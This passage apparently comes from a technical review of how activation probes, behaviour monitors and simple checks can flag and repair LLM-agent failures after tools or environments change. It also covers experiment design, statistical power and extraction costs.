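The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because neither had learned what all 28 tools did before the first change, and an agent missing some of that information cannot always trace the cycle. Gemini still completed 90% of the episodes with moving names, and Sonnet completed all of them. For strong models with plenty of steps, a poor diagnosis led mainly to wasted actions. This kind of search would be much more harmful in an environment where each wrong call could delete something.

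A diagnosis also determines whether the agent should change its plan at all. The agent should usually repeat a call after a timeout, but not after a renaming. Toh and colleagues made 15% of valid calls time out at random. Sonnet immediately repeated the call after 71.8% of these timeouts, while GPT-OSS-20B never did. An error score could be as high after a timeout as after a renaming, so a system that always replanned in response would make some agents abandon tools that still worked.

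Developers can also improve diagnosis and revision directly through training and prompting. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 command-line tasks, and it solved 11.1% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks. When changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, it solved 29.5%. Prompting this model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised the figure to 32.6%, and training with the prompt from the start raised it to 37.9%. Success on the unchanged tasks rose too. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added at most 0.9 points, and one such reward lowered success to 25.1%. These gains come from a small model that was initially poor at the changed tasks, but any trigger should be compared against them.

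### When the agent has already seen the error

An alarm is useful only if the agent does something different afterwards. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that seeing an error can make very small models more likely to repeat the call that caused it. The experiment tested six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list.

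Gumaan measured how probable a failed call was before and after the call and its error message appeared in the model's context:

G = log P(call | context before) − log P(call | context with the failed call and its error)

G is positive when the error message makes the failed call less likely, as intended. It was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38, or about −1.03 per token. The odds of each token in the failed call therefore rose by a factor of about 2.8 (e^1.03) on average.

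When the comparison covered only four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The model could also write something other than these four calls, so this is not the probability that it would actually write the failed one. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate varied widely between models, from 43% for the smallest to zero for two others.

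To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not mention success or failure. Most of the effect remained. Having the call's text in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models seem to have been copying what they had just written rather than misreading the error.

This affects how a system should respond to an alarm. A warning that quotes the failed call puts its text into the context again. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls made no real difference to the probability that it would repeat one. Deleting the failed attempt and restarting from the same point led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the standard transcript, because a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same call in the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong worked best, removing 76% of the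 effect. A rollback may therefore need to keep some record of the failure, but not the call itself.

The effect may not hold in larger models. It was weaker in the larger models of each family, and a line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the figure.

Larger models sometimes repeat a failed approach with small variations. In one of Toh and colleagues' episodes, Qwen 3.6 27B had been searching for files with a tool called fn_fc40. After the tool names were reassigned, fn_fc40 returned an empty list. The model kept calling it with different search patterns and suggested that the file name might end in a number. The export agent made almost exactly the same mistake. An alarm might have interrupted the loop, but the model would still have needed to consider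 that the tool had changed.

Making agents gather more evidence does not necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues required their agents to test a minimum number of cases before every batch of decisions. The average number of distinct tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by an average of 2.0 points. The researchers suggest that the agents chose uninformative tests, although they did not measure this directly. When the agents could instead see the outcomes of all their earlier decisions, scores rose by 9.4 points.

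These extra tests took place at fixed points, whether or not the rule had changed. A trigger could time them better. In the standard setting, agents identified the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier tests after it (the average within-model correlation was 0.37). Repeating an earlier test might be a useful response to an alarm, because a different result would be direct evidence of a change.

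### Whether activations give warning after a change

The closest experiment to a test of an activation-based alarm in a changed environment used a simulated robot arm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They ran five tasks 20 times each. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

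The researchers trained linear probes on activations from three of the model's 32 layers to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The best probe, at layer 16, had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle. A baseline without activations measured how much the robot's chosen action varied when the researchers slightly altered the image. Its AUROC was 0.496, about chance.

The probe's AUROC of 0.972 comes from comparing different moments in runs that all failed. It therefore measures how well the probe detects that a failing run is close to failure, not how well it predicts which runs will fail. Steps near a failure also tend to come late in a run, so a probe that tracked progress through the task could score well too. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this possibility, and a comparison with a simple step counter would test it.

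The test runs also used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so the probe may have learned features of those particular situations. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was much less impressive. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the precision averaged over all thresholds, was 0.352. AUROC can be high while AUPRC is low when few steps come just before a failure. With 30 such steps and 1,000 others, for example, a threshold that catches 80% of the 30 and flags 5% of the 1,000 produces 24 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 32%.

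The probe did considerably worse when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. Without retraining, its AUROC on failed runs fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. The probe had therefore learned something that applied to more than black rectangles, but most of its alarms would have been false. Changing the image's colours caused no failures, so that test did not show whether the probe could detect them. Podolinsky and colleagues' robot probe also did worse in unfamiliar conditions, where operators most need such a signal, detecting fewer failures in time on new tasks than on familiar ones.

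Warnings were also frequent when nothing had changed. With normal images, the layer 16 probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run, at a threshold set on those same runs. Some may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with normal images. But a system that interrupted the robot at each warning would have disrupted many good runs, a risk that Vasudev and colleagues measured in language agents.

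Mahato and Ren tried three simple responses to a warning: repeating the last action, sending a dummy action, and ending the run. They treat these tests as exploratory and point out that none of the responses identifies what is wrong with the scene. Their main results concern detection and do not establish that the warning helps the robot recover.

### Replanning when an expectation fails

A system can also detect a change without reading activations, by comparing what it predicted with what happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) does this for an agent that works with a partner in Overcooked, a cooking game. The two have to divide the work, and the partner may switch jobs without saying so. If the agent then keeps following its old plan, it may do the same job as its partner.

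Their agent keeps a probability for each job that the partner might be doing. After each observed action, a small program updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule:

new probability of a job ∝ old probability × probability of the observed action if the partner were doing that job

Suppose the agent assigns an 80% probability to its partner fetching onions and 20% to its partner serving soup. The partner then walks towards the serving counter, which it would do 5% of the time if it were fetching onions and 60% of the time if it were serving soup. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for onions and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for soup. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 25% for onions and 75% for soup.

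Before making this update, the program checks whether the action contradicts the old belief. If the threshold is 10%, the 5% probability counts as a contradiction. The program checks first because after the update the agent already believes that its partner is serving soup, and the action no longer looks surprising. To avoid reacting to every odd movement, the program interrupts the agent only if the action contradicts the old belief, that belief was stable and confident, the agent is in the middle of a job, and enough time has passed since the last interruption.

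Goel and colleagues compared this rule with replanning at regular intervals, after certain events, or whenever another language model recommended it. Simple triggers could earn a similar reward, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode. The paper reports the rule's reduction in replanning inconsistently, as one order of magnitude in the abstract and about two in the introduction. The rule also reduced failures to revise after a correct diagnosis, in which the agent had the right belief about its partner but chose an unsuitable job anyway.

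The method improves on a plain error score because the calculation that raises the alarm also suggests what has changed, so the agent can replan knowing that its partner is probably serving soup. But the designers have to list the partner's possible jobs in advance and predict how it would act in each one. That is feasible in a small game but much harder on a company's computer system, where almost anything could change.

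The export agent could still use a simpler check. A program could count the files and, if none of the 40 expected files had arrived, report this to the agent and prompt it to list the available commands. This would catch the problem on the first attempt without access to activations. A probe would be more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a check for, if the activations contained some sign of them.

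It is still unclear whether an activation-based trigger would help a language agent after its tools or files change, because none of these experiments tested this. The four benchmark evaluations measured agents' behavior but not their activations, and Mahato and Ren read activations only in a robot with altered camera images. AGNI's pairs would suit such a test because they include the same task with and without the change. Some of the models that struggled with them, such as GPT-OSS-120B, also have public weights, so researchers can read their activations.

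## Measuring the gain and counting the cost

A test built on AGNI's pairs would have to separate the effect of reading activations from the effect of interrupting the agent at all. An agent that succeeds more often with an activation trigger may only be benefiting from a second attempt, which any interruption would give it. To separate these effects, researchers can run both versions of every task, changed and unchanged, under five conditions that differ only in what triggers the response.

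### Five conditions

Suppose the response is always the same. The program pauses the agent, tells it that something may be wrong, and has it list the available commands. The conditions would be:

| Condition | When the program interrupts | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Never | The starting point for every gain and loss |
| Random | At random steps, as often as the activation trigger does | Compared with no intervention, the effect of interruption itself |
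| Visible behaviour | When a monitor of the agent's text, actions and tool results passes its threshold | Compared with random, the value of timing based on what anyone can observe |
| Activation | When the probe's score passes its threshold | Compared with visible behaviour, what the internal signal adds |
| Perfect | At the first evidence of the change, and never on unchanged tasks | Compared with activation, what a better detector could still add |

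The random trigger has to interrupt as often as the one being tested because interruptions alone can do harm. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted Qwen at random on HotpotQA, its success rate fell from 57.0% to 48.3% with interruptions at 20% of steps, and to 41.7% at 50%. A trigger that interrupts less often could therefore look better even if its scores contained no information. The random trigger should also use the average rate over both versions of the tasks, since a higher rate on the changed ones would make its interruptions depend on which version is running.

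Researchers can build the perfect trigger because they introduced the change themselves. For the export agent, it would interrupt right after the first empty list. Human judgement would be a weaker basis for the trigger, because annotators in a small study, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), agreed poorly on when to intervene.

### Failures that the response cannot fix

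Even a perfect failure predictor would not be enough to decide when to intervene, because some failing runs cannot be rescued. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point, then either let the agent carry on, handed the task to an expert, or quit. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the predictor cannot separate these cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

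The researchers then changed only the training label, keeping the same inputs and type of predictor. The new predictor estimated how well a handover would turn out, including its cost, instead of whether the run would fail. The average shortfall from the best of the three choices fell from 0.513 to 0.094, on a scale where quitting is worth zero.

These comparisons used an ideal expert, but the researchers also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with handovers to GPT-5.4. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Both controllers could also quit, so the difference in success could come from better quitting, better handovers or both. In the offline comparisons, the benefit was much smaller on ScienceWorld and on two sets of reasoning questions. It would still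 be worth adding a sixth condition to the test, with a probe trained to predict whether the response will help.

### What to record

Researchers would need at least five measures for each condition:

- the success rate on changed tasks
- the share of successes lost on unchanged tasks
- the delay, in steps, between the first evidence of the change and the first alarm, with missed changes reported separately
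- the number of interruptions per run
- the tokens used per completed task, including those spent on checks and failed runs.

For a tool-need probe, the accuracy lost per saved call would be a useful addition.

The unchanged tasks matter because nothing changes in most real runs. Suppose a trigger raises success by 10 points when something has changed and lowers it by 1 point when nothing has. If changes affect 5% of runs, the overall effect is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1, a loss of about half a point. The trigger raises overall success only if changes affect more than 1/11 of runs, or about 9%. If a trigger raises success equally on the changed and unchanged versions of a task, it has improved the agent in general rather than its handling of change in particular.

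### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose each changed task runs once with the activation trigger and once with the visible-behaviour trigger. On 9% of tasks only the first run succeeds, and on 6% only the second does. The outcome therefore differs on 15% of tasks, and the net gain is 3 points. McNemar's test compares the 9% with the 6% and ignores the tasks where both runs end the same way. The number of tasks it needs is

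n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − G²))² / G²

where D is the share of tasks whose outcome differs and G is the net gain. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the probability of detecting a gain that really exists. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tools on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. With D = 0.15 and G = 0.03, n is about 1,300.

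Out of 1,300 tasks, about 195 would have different outcomes under the two triggers, 117 in favour of the activation trigger and 78 against, for an expected lead of 39. If the triggers were equally good, chance would typically produce a lead of about √195, or 14, in either direction. A lead has to exceed 1.96 × 14, or about 27, to be significant at the 5% level. If the expected lead is 39, the observed lead will exceed 27 about 80% of the time. The standard or "mid-p" version of McNemar's test is the better choice, since *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version has considerably less power.

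The assumption that 15% of outcomes differ may be too low. The earlier estimate from Vasudev and colleagues' figures was that repeating Qwen's HotpotQA runs would change the outcome on about 22% of questions. At that rate, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,900 tasks. AGNI has 345 pairs, enough to detect a gain of just under 6 points if 15% of outcomes differ.

Running the same tasks several times reduces the noise, but 345 tasks run four times give less information than 1,380 different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. The analysis therefore has to treat each task's runs as a group. Vasudev and colleagues ran 202 ALFWorld tasks three times and estimated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 4 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gain they reported.

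The score from a single pass through a benchmark is unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

With 1,300 pairs, two versions of each task and five conditions, the full experiment requires 13,000 runs. Showing that the gain is 3 points larger on changed tasks than on unchanged ones would take roughly twice as many runs, because chance affects both gains.

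### Getting the activations out

Calculating a probe's score takes very little time. Sun and colleagues' tool-need probe adds less than 1 millisecond per task, because the model has to process the prompt anyway and the probe only computes a weighted sum. The controller in *Calibration Is Not Control* takes 1.4 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. Acting on the score usually takes far longer, because the model has to read a warning and write more text.

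Extracting activations from the software that runs the model can be slower than scoring them. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes how vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, now extracts them. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, saving activations from four layers for an 8,000-token prompt produces 268 megabytes of data. A probe that reads one token at one layer needs only about 8 kilobytes of that data.

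In Project DMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM's method slowed prompt processing by about 20% with one request at a time and 42% with 32 at once. Project DMX makes a competing tool, so these figures need independent confirmation. Developers can avoid much of the work by saving fewer activations. According to the documentation for the add-on *vLLM Hook*, fetching only the last token's activation takes the same time regardless of prompt length.

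The version of vLLM's method that Schmitt-Ulms describes also saves activations only for the prompt, not for text the model generates. To score a drafted tool call before it runs, the operator would have to send the call back to the model as part of a new prompt. This adds a request to every checked step, and the figure of 1 millisecond doesn't include the time for that request.

Yeats and colleagues generated the tool calls with an earlier version of vLLM that gave access only to the last layer, although their probes did best in the middle to late layers. To get activations from the other layers, they then passed each prompt and finished call through Hugging Face's Transformers library. This replay was fast because the model didn't have to generate new text. But Schmitt-Ulms warns that the two programs can produce slightly different activations, so developers should check that a probe trained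 on replayed runs gives the same scores in the live system.

Only the company that runs a closed model can use a probe on it, because commercial interfaces return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. All 18 models that Yeats and colleagues tested had public weights.

### Labels and refitting

Fitting a linear probe takes seconds, but collecting the labels can take thousands of runs. Sun and colleagues had each model answer 900 training tasks without tools. Ruan and colleagues used 800 complete runs for every combination of model and environment. An operator who wants a certified limit on lost runs needs more. An export agent that runs once a night would take over two years to produce 800 runs, so its operator would have to generate them in a test environment and introduce faults to get enough failures.

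Labelling steps by sampling continuations requires many extra runs. If 800 runs have ten steps each and developers sample five continuations from every step, they need 40,000 partial runs. Labelling whether an intervention helps also requires extra runs, because developers have to try the intervention. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that running both the original agent and the handover from each point took 2.08 times as much computation on ALFWorld as running the agent alone. In a separate experiment, a controller they trained on only the quarter of the extra branches with the least certain predictions kept 92% of the gain.

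Developers have to repeat much of this work whenever they replace the model. The new model's activations may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, the old probe's weights may point in a direction that now means something else. Changing the tasks is less drastic, but accuracy can still fall a long way, as it did with the OpenVLA probe. Either change requires new labelled runs, and the probe may work best on a different layer. At the scale Ruan and colleagues used, updating the model every three months would require 3,200 labelled runs a year for a single environment.

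### What happens after the first interruption

Developers usually fit a probe and choose its threshold on uninterrupted runs. Once the system interrupts a run, the warning enters the context and affects every later activation. The export agent's activations might then resemble those of a failing run even when the export is going well.

A modest rise in scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the scores of good runs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 5% of them. If a warning raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 26%. The extra alarms trigger more warnings, which may raise the scores again. The text-based critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested often set off a similar chain of interruptions, as in the *Roseanne* example.

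Steering can lower the score by itself, so the system may stop intervening while the agent is still making the mistake.

The relationship between score and outcome changes too, even if the activations do not. If 80% of runs with a certain score fail without intervention, and intervening rescues a quarter of those, only 60% fail in the running system. The score then overestimates the risk of failure because the intervention works. Stopping runs early also changes which ones remain, so a round 5 threshold that developers set using all runs may not suit those that passed the first four checks.

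Developers can reduce these problems by including interrupted runs in the training and calibration data. The random condition is a good source of these, since it interrupts good and bad runs at many points. But a refitted probe will trigger at different moments, which will again create new states. Developers may have to repeat the process, then freeze the probe and test it on new tasks with the responses switched on. They should report false alarms before the first interruption separately from those after it.

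The live test with GPT-5.4 only partly addresses the problem. Each intervention either handed the task to the stronger model, which finished it, or ended the task, so the controller never had to score a run it had already interrupted. A system that warns the same agent several times would have to score such runs, which is harder.

### Cheaper monitors of visible behaviour

The activation trigger also has to compete with monitors that need no access to the model's internals. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that reads each step's text, the probabilities of its tokens, and details of the tool calls. It learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, so it needs no examples of failure. It then measures how surprising each new step is and adds up the surprise:

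new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

Suppose a running total adds each step's surprise minus an allowance of 0.5, and never falls below zero. Surprises of 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 would give totals of 0, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.6. The total would cross an alarm threshold of 2.5 at the fourth step, although no single surprise exceeds 1.5. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and preparing its data takes another 0.7.

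The monitor's best-known result is detecting 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%. That figure comes from simulated data fed directly into the monitor, with no language model involved, although an abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* on Hugging Face attributes it to 2,823 agent runs. On real runs of a long research task, the monitor detected 57% of a Qwen agent's failures and 38% of a Gemini agent's at the same false-alarm budget. On AFTraj-2K, a collection from another research group, it detected only 4.8% at a 5% budget, even though its AUROC was 0.745. Most of those failures ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time for surprise to build up.

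This monitor also needs refitting. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen agent and applied it to a Llama agent doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Healthy runs are easier to collect than labelled failures, but somebody still has to confirm that they are healthy.

Simple checks did better than the monitor where developers knew what to look for. Dubey's checks recalculated a total from the tool results and tested whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the good runs. Dubey had written the checks after examining failures in the same set, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 good runs. All these tasks had totals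 that a program could recalculate, which many agents' tasks lack.

The checks also made repair easier. In 55 runs with wrong answers, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts. Retrying from there fixed 16% of the runs, and retrying after telling the agent which check had failed, but not the right answer, fixed 45%. The message therefore doesn't account for the whole 45%, since a plain retry fixed some runs too. Over 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled.

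Dubey, citing Ruan and colleagues, accepts that activations give a better signal than visible behaviour when an operator can access them, but did not test a probe on these runs. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, Ruan and colleagues' probe saved 42.2% of tokens at 95% recall, compared with 24.8% for simple behavioural features. The visible-behaviour condition should use something stronger than those features, such as Dubey's monitor combined with task-specific checks. Otherwise, the test could credit activations with information that a few lines of ordinary code would have found.
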